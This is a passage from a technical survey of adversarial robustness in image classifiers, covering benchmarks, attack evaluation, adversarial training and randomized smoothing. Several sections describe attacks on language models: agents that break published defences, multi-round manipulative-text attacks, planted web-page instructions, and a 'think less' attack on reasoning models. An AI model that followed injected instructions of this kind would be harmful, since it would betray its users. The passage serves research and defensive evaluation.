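The full version of AutoAttack can also miss errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author review, cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack targets cases in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction.

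### RobustBench and the k-Winners-Take-All case

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the maximum perturbation size, which for l∞ attacks is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The maintainers run the test themselves and admit only models that meet three conditions.

Croce and colleagues rank only models that meet three conditions. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, it must give the same answer each time it receives the same input, and it must not run an optimisation loop while answering, as a filter might when it searches for a cleaner version of each picture. They excluded other designs because no standard attack tests them reliably, and because such designs have usually made attacks harder without making models much more robust. They admit that these exclusions may bias the ranking, and say they will relax the conditions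 once better tests exist.

Entrants must also publish a paper on their method and give the maintainers the trained model. A model that doesn't yet meet these requirements can be listed temporarily as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the ranking shows that result beside AutoAttack's.

The entry for k-Winners-Take-All shows why the second figure matters. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer produces (3.0, 2.9), it passes on (3.0, 0). If a slight change to the picture raises the second output to 3.1, the layer passes on (0, 3.1) instead. The gradient at the original picture reflects only the first output, so it can't be used to predict this jump. The defence was designed to mask gradients in this way.

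| Test of the k-Winners-Take-All model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack, gradient-based parts only | above 28.5% |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 18.50% |
| Square Attack restarted 30 times, with one run of APGD-CE | 7.40% |

After the white-box attacks finished, Square Attack had lowered the figure by more than 10 points, which is the black-box warning sign again. Croce and colleagues therefore ran it 30 times instead of once. Because Square Attack searches randomly, a later run can succeed where the first failed. If one run has a 10% chance of fooling the model on a given picture, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent runs will fool it.

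The 7.40% robust accuracy is still an upper bound. RobustBench cites an adaptive attack that reduced the accuracy of a different k-Winners-Take-All model to 0.16%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points.

Stronger tests have lowered other scores too. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. Its score fell to 73.10%, below the leader's 73.71%, under an attack that replaced its unusual layer with a smoother one when computing gradients. Another model, an existing robust network with a new block added, scored 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the original network also fooled this model and lowered its score to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

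A model's rank is also weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of change. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types in which accuracy under the worst attack type was below random guessing. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

### Language models as testers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could automate them. It contains 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a training course. A language-model agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual perturbation budgets. The agent breaks a defence if robust accuracy falls below half of clean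 accuracy.

The first results appeared in March 2025. The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger agents in July.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 63% of research defences that survived aren't necessarily robust. In the March tests, the agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31% instead of 21%. A successful attack doesn't prove that the idea behind a defence is flawed either, since some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone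 who uses the benchmark to report failed attempts and the amount of computation used, so that readers can compare how much each method needs.

These results are more than a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote attack algorithms against language models that outperformed the published ones. It now seems possible to automate some adaptive attacks, although the best 2025 agents still failed on most research code.

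### Testing a hidden API

Three of AutoAttack's four parts need gradients, so an outsider can't run them on an API. The fourth, Square Attack, can overstate robustness when used alone. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), it left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a higher robust accuracy than any of the other three did. White-box attacks normally lower accuracy more, since someone with the parameters can do everything an outsider can and more. Label-only tests can overstate robustness too. Croce and colleagues say that a ranking based on the RayS attack tended to give figures even higher than the defenders' own.

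A black-box test alone overstates robustness unless the model masks its gradients heavily. A company that wants a realistic figure for its own service should test with access to the model's parameters. Athalye and colleagues argue that a believable threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

An outsider's result also depends on the number of queries. Let S(q) be the share of initially correct images on which the attack succeeds within q queries. Then

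robust accuracy after q queries = clean accuracy × (1 − S(q)).

With 90% clean accuracy and S(1,000) = 50%, robust accuracy after 1,000 queries is 45%. The whole curve is more useful than one point on it. In the earlier label-only comparison, RayS eventually fooled the model on every photograph, but a test that stopped at 50 queries would have made the model look fairly robust.

Attacks on language-model agents show a similar rise, though they use manipulative text instead of small perturbations. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested an attacking model that could read the defender's replies and try again. The attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% within fifteen rounds.

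Median query counts, like the means discussed earlier, can mislead if they leave out failures. Suppose attack A fools a model on three of five images, after 100, 200 and 300 queries, and fails on the other two at a limit of 10,000. Attack B needs 90, 180 and 270 queries for the same three images and solves the other two in 4,000 and 6,000. B is better on every image, but its median over successes is 270, while A's is 200. Counting each failure as "more than 10,000" corrects this by raising A's median to 300. If an attack fails on more than half the images, its median is above the limit.

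Some services give different answers to the same input. If a service mislabels an unaltered photograph 2% of the time, an attack that sends it 200 harmless variations has a 98% chance of getting at least one wrong label. The tester would then record a success that the perturbation didn't cause. To check for this, the tester can resend the final image several times, send the original equally often, and compare the error rates.

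The tester must also decide how many wrong answers count as an error. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required ten wrong answers out of ten. A picture that the model gets wrong 80% of the time meets that standard 11% of the time. But someone who needs just one wrong answer and can keep trying has an 89% chance of getting it within ten queries, even with a picture that the model gets wrong only 20% of the time. Requiring ten out of ten suits a claim that an attack is reliable, while counting a single wrong answer better reflects the risk to a service that allows retries.

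Companies can change a model without telling anyone, as Juuti's group found when Google's service no longer mistook the photo of skiers for a dog. If the model changes during a test, the result combines data from two models. To detect a change, a tester can send the same set of images at the start, during the test and at the end. If an update changes 5% of answers at random, a set of 60 images has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the service can give different answers to the same image, the tester has to compare error rates instead of single answers.

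### Sampling error

A test on a sample of images also has ordinary statistical error. If the measured robust accuracy is p on n images, the 95% interval is about

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ).

For p = 64%, this gives:

| Images tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 55% to 73% |
| 1,000 | 61% to 67% |
| 10,000 | 63% to 65% |

Halving the error takes four times as many images, which is expensive if each needs thousands of queries. If testers try two models on separate sets of 100 images, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same images usually reduces this margin. Small samples are enough to detect large effects. On the 60 web-shop pages, the interval was 28.3% to 51.7% before the adaptive attack and 1.7% to 16.7% after it, so the fall is clear even though neither figure is precise.

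An attack that fails on all 100 test images may still have a success rate above zero. If its true rate were 3%, it would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time.

The confidence interval accounts for the choice of images but not for the strength of the attack. With 10,000 images, the interval around the original 52.4% for k-Winners-Take-All would have been about one point either way, but that figure was at least 45 points too high.

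### What to report, and to whom

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for others to test, such as 90% accuracy under an l∞ budget of 0.031 with full white-box access. A claim about an API needs more detail, because readers can't download the model and try again. A report should state:

- the model's version, if the company publishes one, and the dates of the test
- the norm and budget, and whether they apply to the uploaded file or to the resized picture
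- what the API returned, and anything else the attacker knew or used, such as substitute models
- the attack, its settings, and the query limit per image
- the rule for success, including how many repeated answers it requires and who judges free text
- the number of images, how the tester chose them, the clean accuracy and the failures

Athalye et al. object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust. A query limit is easier to justify, because services count queries and charge for them, but evaluations still have to report it with the result.

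Outside testers should get permission before they start. A full test can involve sending thousands of altered versions of each image, which a service may treat as abuse or forbid in its terms. Written permission that names the accounts, dates and number of queries protects both sides and lets the company confirm whether the model changed during the test.

Testers should then tell the company their results before publishing them. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen defences and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. All but one group replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr's group also released its code publicly, which made sense for research models. With a live service, a tester can give the company the working examples and publish only the measurement method and success rates until the company has had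 time to respond.

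## Training on adversarial examples

Athalye's group attacked nine defences in 2018, and only the two that trained the model on adversarial examples kept their claimed accuracy. Adversarial training still produces the most robust image classifiers. It also suits a model behind an API, because the protection is in the model's parameters and doesn't depend on what the API hides.

### One training step

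The goal is to choose the parameters θ that make the robust risk from the first section as small as possible:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

One training step first approximates the inner maximum and then takes a small step towards the outer minimum:

1. Take a batch of training images x with their right labels y.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) on each image, with θ held fixed, to find a damaging δ within the budget.
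3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Change the parameters to reduce that loss: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y), where η is a small step size.

The gradient in step 4 would be the gradient of the worst-case loss if δ were the true worst perturbation. PGD only approximates that perturbation, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the attack. The perturbations also go out of date as soon as θ changes, so the attack has to run again for every batch.

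Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a weaker attack in an early version of adversarial training. Their ImageNet classifiers became more robust to single-step attacks. Some of the models did better on adversarial images than on clean ones, because the attack had used the correct label to build each perturbation and the models had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

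Single-step training takes much less compute than multi-step training and can work well, but its robust accuracy can also collapse. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the single-step method N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, close to the 23.78% from ten-step PGD training. At 32/255, N-FGSM scored zero, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

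An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. Adversarial training with ten attack steps adds ten more passes in each direction, making eleven of each. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact count. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes when it computes gradients for the parameters, but only about as much as one when it stops at the image, as it does during the attack. Ten attack steps are therefore equivalent to 20 forward passes and the update to 3, for a total of 23, compared with 3 for ordinary training. The paper uses a variant called TRADES, which brings the total to 27, nine times the ordinary amount. Adversarial training doesn't change the computation needed to answer a customer's query.

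### What TRADES trades

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It separates being right on the clean image from being consistent around it:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ].

Here p(x) is the model's list of confidences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) · ln( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) ), which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how much consistency counts. The second term doesn't depend on the correct label, so if a model classifies a panda as a gibbon for every perturbation within the budget, only the first term penalizes that error.

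Suppose one choice of parameters for a two-class classifier gives "panda" a confidence of 0.90 on the clean picture and 0.60 under attack, while another gives 0.80 and 0.75. The first has a clean loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.226, and the second has a clean loss of 0.223 and a divergence of 0.007. The first has the lower TRADES loss if β is below about 0.54, and the second does if β is higher.

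A larger β does not always increase robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.69% and 71.31%, a range small enough to be mostly chance. Earlier work had found that 5 was the best value for WideResNet, the convolutional design behind most leading CIFAR-10 entries, so β has to be tuned for each architecture.

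### Progress on the leaderboard

These figures for CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255 are from the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking. Robust accuracy is the best-known value under AutoAttack or a stronger test.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
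| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Gains in robust accuracy have slowed, from about 22 points in the first two years to about 8 in the next four, and the 2024 entry still led the leaderboard in April 2026. Wu's group reports a higher robust accuracy of 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a large transformer. However, the group ran AutoAttack itself, and the model was not on the April leaderboard.

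Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of clean images correctly and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, where the usual attack budget is only 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. That entry uses MeanSparse, the method whose CIFAR-10 score fell when testers adapted the attack to it, so 62.12% may be too high. The AdvXL project, which is not in the ranking, claims 83.9% clean and 71% robust accuracy for a model with about a billion parameters trained on about five billion examples.

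### What brought the gains

Four leaderboard entries use the same network, WideResNet-70-16, with different amounts of data, so comparing them gives a rough measure of what the data contributed. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
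| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training recipes also changed, so the data doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, the last row has half as many added images as the row above it and scores 4.6 points higher, which suggests that quality mattered more than quantity.

Larger networks also helped. With the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for a small ResNet to 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16.

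Generated images help mainly by preventing overfitting. A robust model has to correctly classify every version of an image within the perturbation budget, which is much harder to learn from examples than classifying the image itself. A large network can learn to do this for 50,000 training images and still fail for new ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer for 1,000 passes over the original images alone, it scored 77.16% on clean test images and 56.85% under PGD. Training only on generated images raised those scores to 94.41% and 73.56%, and the best mixture, nine generated images to one real one, was barely better.

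*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the internal features of a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates these images, as a second training signal. It reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when the training set already contains generated images.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson's group asked how far more of the same would go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven generators of different quality, then fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For perfect generated images it reads

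L = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The small exponents are the main obstacle. Halving the second term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 20 times as many images.

The constant 0.48 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% under the group's conversion from loss to accuracy. Imperfect images raise the constant. It was 0.56 for one of the best generators in the study, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. These ceilings are well above any measured accuracy, so they depend on the formula holding far outside the data used to derive it.

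The near-term predictions held up. The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The smaller network is also cheaper to run, which matters to a company that answers millions of queries.

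The long-term prediction is that reaching human performance on these tiny pictures would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. The record model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

### Images that people misread too

The best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those altered images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The people labelled an average of about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the altered images correctly. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

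The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one labelled it correctly with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer showed their labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

A model trained on adversarial examples ignores many of the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks, so an attack has to change what the picture appears to show. On 32-by-32-pixel images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range is sometimes enough to do that. Some of the remaining errors are therefore due to flaws in the benchmark, which supports the first section's objection to norms.

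Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. The correction probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the team checked only images that the model got wrong, and removing those can only raise its score. The human estimate also comes from just three colleagues, and the images were not designed to fool people, so 90.46% is not a measure of human robustness. The agreement between the human figure and the ceiling could be partly luck.

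### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that on some data a robust model unavoidably loses clean accuracy. Their example has labels of +1 and −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

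An attacker who is allowed to change each feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on this average to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. A robust classifier therefore has to give up almost five points of clean accuracy, however much data it has. The weak features are the useful but fragile ones described in the first section.

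The proof covers an invented distribution and doesn't establish how closely photographs resemble it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the training objective, which requires the model's confidences to stay constant throughout the perturbation budget even where the true probabilities change. But its leaderboard result looks like a different point on the same trade-off. With WideResNet-70-16 and a million generated images, it reached 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for the 2021 entry of the same size.

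Better data is a stronger answer to the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, since it raised both. Another approach, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinarily trained ones to measure the remaining loss of clean accuracy. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

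| Ranking | Against a matching architecture | Against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget of 0.5 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ budget of 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, l∞ budget of 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ budget of 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 |

The right-hand column overstates how much accuracy models lose when trained for robustness. Its reference model on ImageNet is CoCa, whose 91.0% accuracy is due in large part to pre-training on billions of images. The middle column is a fairer comparison, though about half of its matches use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

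These averages also include many old models. The CIFAR-10 record holder is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model on the leaderboard. But it trained on 500 million extra images, mostly generated, that the ordinary model did not use, so adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let c be the loss of clean accuracy, r the robust accuracy and q the share of queries that are attacks. If an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

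q > c / (c + r).

For the CIFAR-10 record holder, the threshold is about 1.5% of queries. For the average ImageNet entry, with c = 8.5 and r = 46.7, it is about 15%, far more than most services are likely to receive. Both figures are calculated as if all errors were equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the ImageNet threshold falls to about 0.2%. A content filter might well meet that condition, while a service that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

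### Changes that the training left out

Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of perturbation used in training. A model can withstand attacks bounded in one norm and fail under another, as a linear example shows. Suppose two models each compute a linear score from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, using weights whose absolute values sum to 1. One model puts all its weight on a single value, and the other spreads it evenly. An l∞ attack at 8/255 can shift either score by 0.031, so training against that attack does not favor either model. An l2 attack of length 0.5 can shift the first score by 0.5 but the second by only 0.009.

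Researchers therefore usually train a separate model for each norm, as Wu's group did for its l∞ and l2 results. Talluri argues that testing under a single norm hides a model's worst failures, and proposes testing ten l∞ models, from strong to weak in the RobustBench ranking, under l2 and l1 (the sum of the absolute changes) as well. The benchmark Talluri cites supports this argument, since the worst of its nine attack types reduced accuracy to below chance. Ordinary image corruption can expose the same weakness, as when Ford's adversarially trained network handled reduced contrast much worse than a normally trained one.

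Adversarial training also protects less as the perturbation budget grows. For CIFAR-100 networks trained with ten-step PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports robust accuracies of 23.78% at 8/255, 15.61% at 12/255 and 10.93% at 16/255. The attacks on commercial vision-language models described earlier used 16/255, so a company that relied on a score at 4/255 or 8/255 would not know how well its model resists them.

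### Robust image encoders

Training a whole vision-language model against attacks would be very expensive, but its image encoder is a much smaller part. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tune the encoder alone to minimise

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²,

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder and φ is the new one. This asks the new encoder to give an attacked panda nearly the same encoding that the old one gave the clean panda. The training needs no labels. Since clean images also keep roughly their old encodings, the new encoder can replace the old one without any retraining of the language model.

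This targets the weakness exploited by transfer attacks such as FRA-Attack, which work by moving an image's encoding towards that of another picture. It also has the same limits as other adversarial training, including dependence on a chosen norm and perturbation budget and some loss of detail on clean images.

### Longer reasoning at answer time

Adversarial training requires someone to decide in advance which changes to defend against. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a defence that doesn't require this decision. They let the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation before answering, without adversarial training for the tasks.

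Most of the attacks inserted text, which is a broader threat than a small perturbation. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. On tasks like these, with one clear right answer, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning.

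The image test used pictures that other researchers had altered, with a perturbation size of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. The same pictures had also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. A version of o1 that accepts images classified them more accurately when it reasoned for longer. Its accuracy on the unaltered pictures rose too, so part of the gain was general improvement. Nobody had optimised the pictures against o1, and the prompt listed the possible labels, which may have let the model rule out implausible ones.

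Zaremba and colleagues also report several exceptions:

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers kept finding requests that the rules did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning made little difference.
- Some attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, probably because the model needed a minimum of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.
- A "think less" attack persuaded o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to fool. It worked less well on o1-preview.
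- At a given setting, the answers with unusually long reasoning were often more vulnerable than typical ones, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They succeeded at every reasoning level, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest level, compared with 11.0 at the lowest. The three levels in between gave nearly equal results, from 15.6 to 16.8.

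*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) later narrowed the claim, finding that smaller open models benefit too, but only while the attacker cannot see the reasoning. If the intermediate steps are visible, longer reasoning makes a model less robust. This could happen because each step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. For example, if each step had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the overall chance would be about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. Hiding the steps is only a partial remedy, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that calls outside tools may act on a bad step before it reaches its final answer.

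*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computation for reasoning helps more when the attacked input still resembles the model's training data. Adversarially trained models should therefore benefit most, and the tests, which included white-box attacks on images, fit that prediction. Less robust models also began to benefit when the perturbation budget was small enough.

This may be another reason why extended reasoning made little difference to FRA-Attack, which used the large budget of 16/255.

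## Guarantees from randomized smoothing

The robust accuracies in the last section are upper bounds. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a stated distance of an input, called the certified radius, can change the answer. Randomized smoothing has been the most practical way to obtain a certificate for large image models. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works with black-box access.

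### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + σu) = c ),

where u is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at x + δ for every δ with an l2 length below

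R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the model labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda" and 1% "gibbon". The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 1.16. A perturbation of about that length could change one colour value over its whole range, 1,000 values by about 9 steps each on the 8-bit scale, or all 150,528 values by about 0.76 of a step each.

If pB = 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), the same distance as for the flat decision boundary in the section on noise. Here it holds for a boundary of any shape, because the guarantee covers the vote g and not the classifier f. There may still be an adversarial example for f very close to the photograph, but one error in a small region hardly affects the vote.

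### Why the vote can't flip

In the two-class case, the proof fixes a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x + δ form the same Gaussian cloud as the noisy copies of x, shifted by δ. We know only that f classifies a share pA of the original cloud as "panda". Among all classifiers that meet this condition, the proof finds the one that classifies the smallest share of the shifted cloud as "panda".

A point z is more likely in the shifted cloud than in the original one by the factor

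exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/2σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore answers "panda" where this factor is small and "gibbon" where it is large. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to δ, and σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Shifting the cloud towards that boundary leaves "panda" with a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). In the example, a perturbation of length 1 could reduce the share from 99% to 63%, and one of length 1.16 could reduce it to 50%.

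With more than two classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Setting the two shares equal gives R.

The proof puts no conditions on f, which can be a network of any size and can even answer at random. This is convenient for an API because, if the user adds the noise before uploading, the service's resizing, rounding and compression count as part of f and don't weaken the guarantee. However, the service must treat each noisy copy independently and keep the same model throughout.

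Earlier proofs for smoothing gave smaller certified radii. Cohen et al. showed that their radius R is the largest that pA and pB alone can guarantee, because for any perturbation δ longer than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities has a vote that changes when δ is added to the input.

### The price in queries

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then set pB to one minus that bound.

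Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), which is less than 1 and therefore limits the radius. The last column uses the 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries from the section on returned scores.

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified radius | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | $0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | $2.40 |
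| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | $24 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | $240 |

Multiplying the number of queries by 1,000 multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. The 99.9% confidence applies to each picture separately, so among a million certificates, up to about 1,000 could be wrong.

Answering a query takes far fewer noisy copies of the input than certifying the answer. On one graphics processor, a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph but only 0.15 seconds to classify it by a vote of 100 copies. A company could therefore certify a test set once to learn how robust its service is, then answer customers' queries with small votes. Each query would still take 100 runs of the model, compared with one for an adversarially trained model.

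### Abstention and the choice of noise

When a vote is close, the wrong class may win in a small sample, so Cohen's procedure abstains, returning no label, unless the lead is statistically clear. If two classes share all the votes and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, the winner needs about 67% of 100 votes, 55% of 1,000 or 52% of 10,000. At σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of unaltered ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

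An attacker can cause abstentions on purpose. In the panda example, a perturbation of length 1.04 is inside the certified radius but could reduce the share of "panda" to 60%. A service that used 100 copies would then abstain about nine times in ten. The certificate would still hold because "panda" would remain the most probable answer, but the operator of a content filter would have to decide whether to let the picture through when the filter abstains.

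More noise gives a larger radius only if the model can still recognise the picture. Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the radius if pA stays at 0.99, but leaves it no larger than before if pA falls to 0.88. Cohen's results for ImageNet show the cost:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Limit with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 | 1.91 |
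| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 | 3.81 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76%, so smoothing lowered accuracy by about 9 points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest. The test used 500 images, so the results are uncertain by about four points either way.

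High-resolution pictures tolerate more noise. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages every 16 pixels into one and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger version stays as legible as the smaller one with about four times the σ. The certified l2 radius can then also grow fourfold. But the larger picture has 16 times as many values, and a change of a given size to every value is four times as long in l2, so the guarantee per pixel is no better.

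### Smoothing a model that nobody retrains

Cohen's group trained its classifiers on noisy pictures. An ordinary classifier has hardly seen any, so its votes under heavy noise are poor, and a customer of an API can't retrain it. Salman, in *Denoised smoothing*, describes a remedy from 2020, which places a separate network between the noise and the classifier:

f(x + σu) = classifier( denoiser( x + σu ) ).

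The simplest way to train the denoiser is to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean picture, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. A second way is to train the denoiser so that the classifier gives the cleaned picture the label it gave the original. Someone who knows the classifier's parameters can compute the gradients for this directly.

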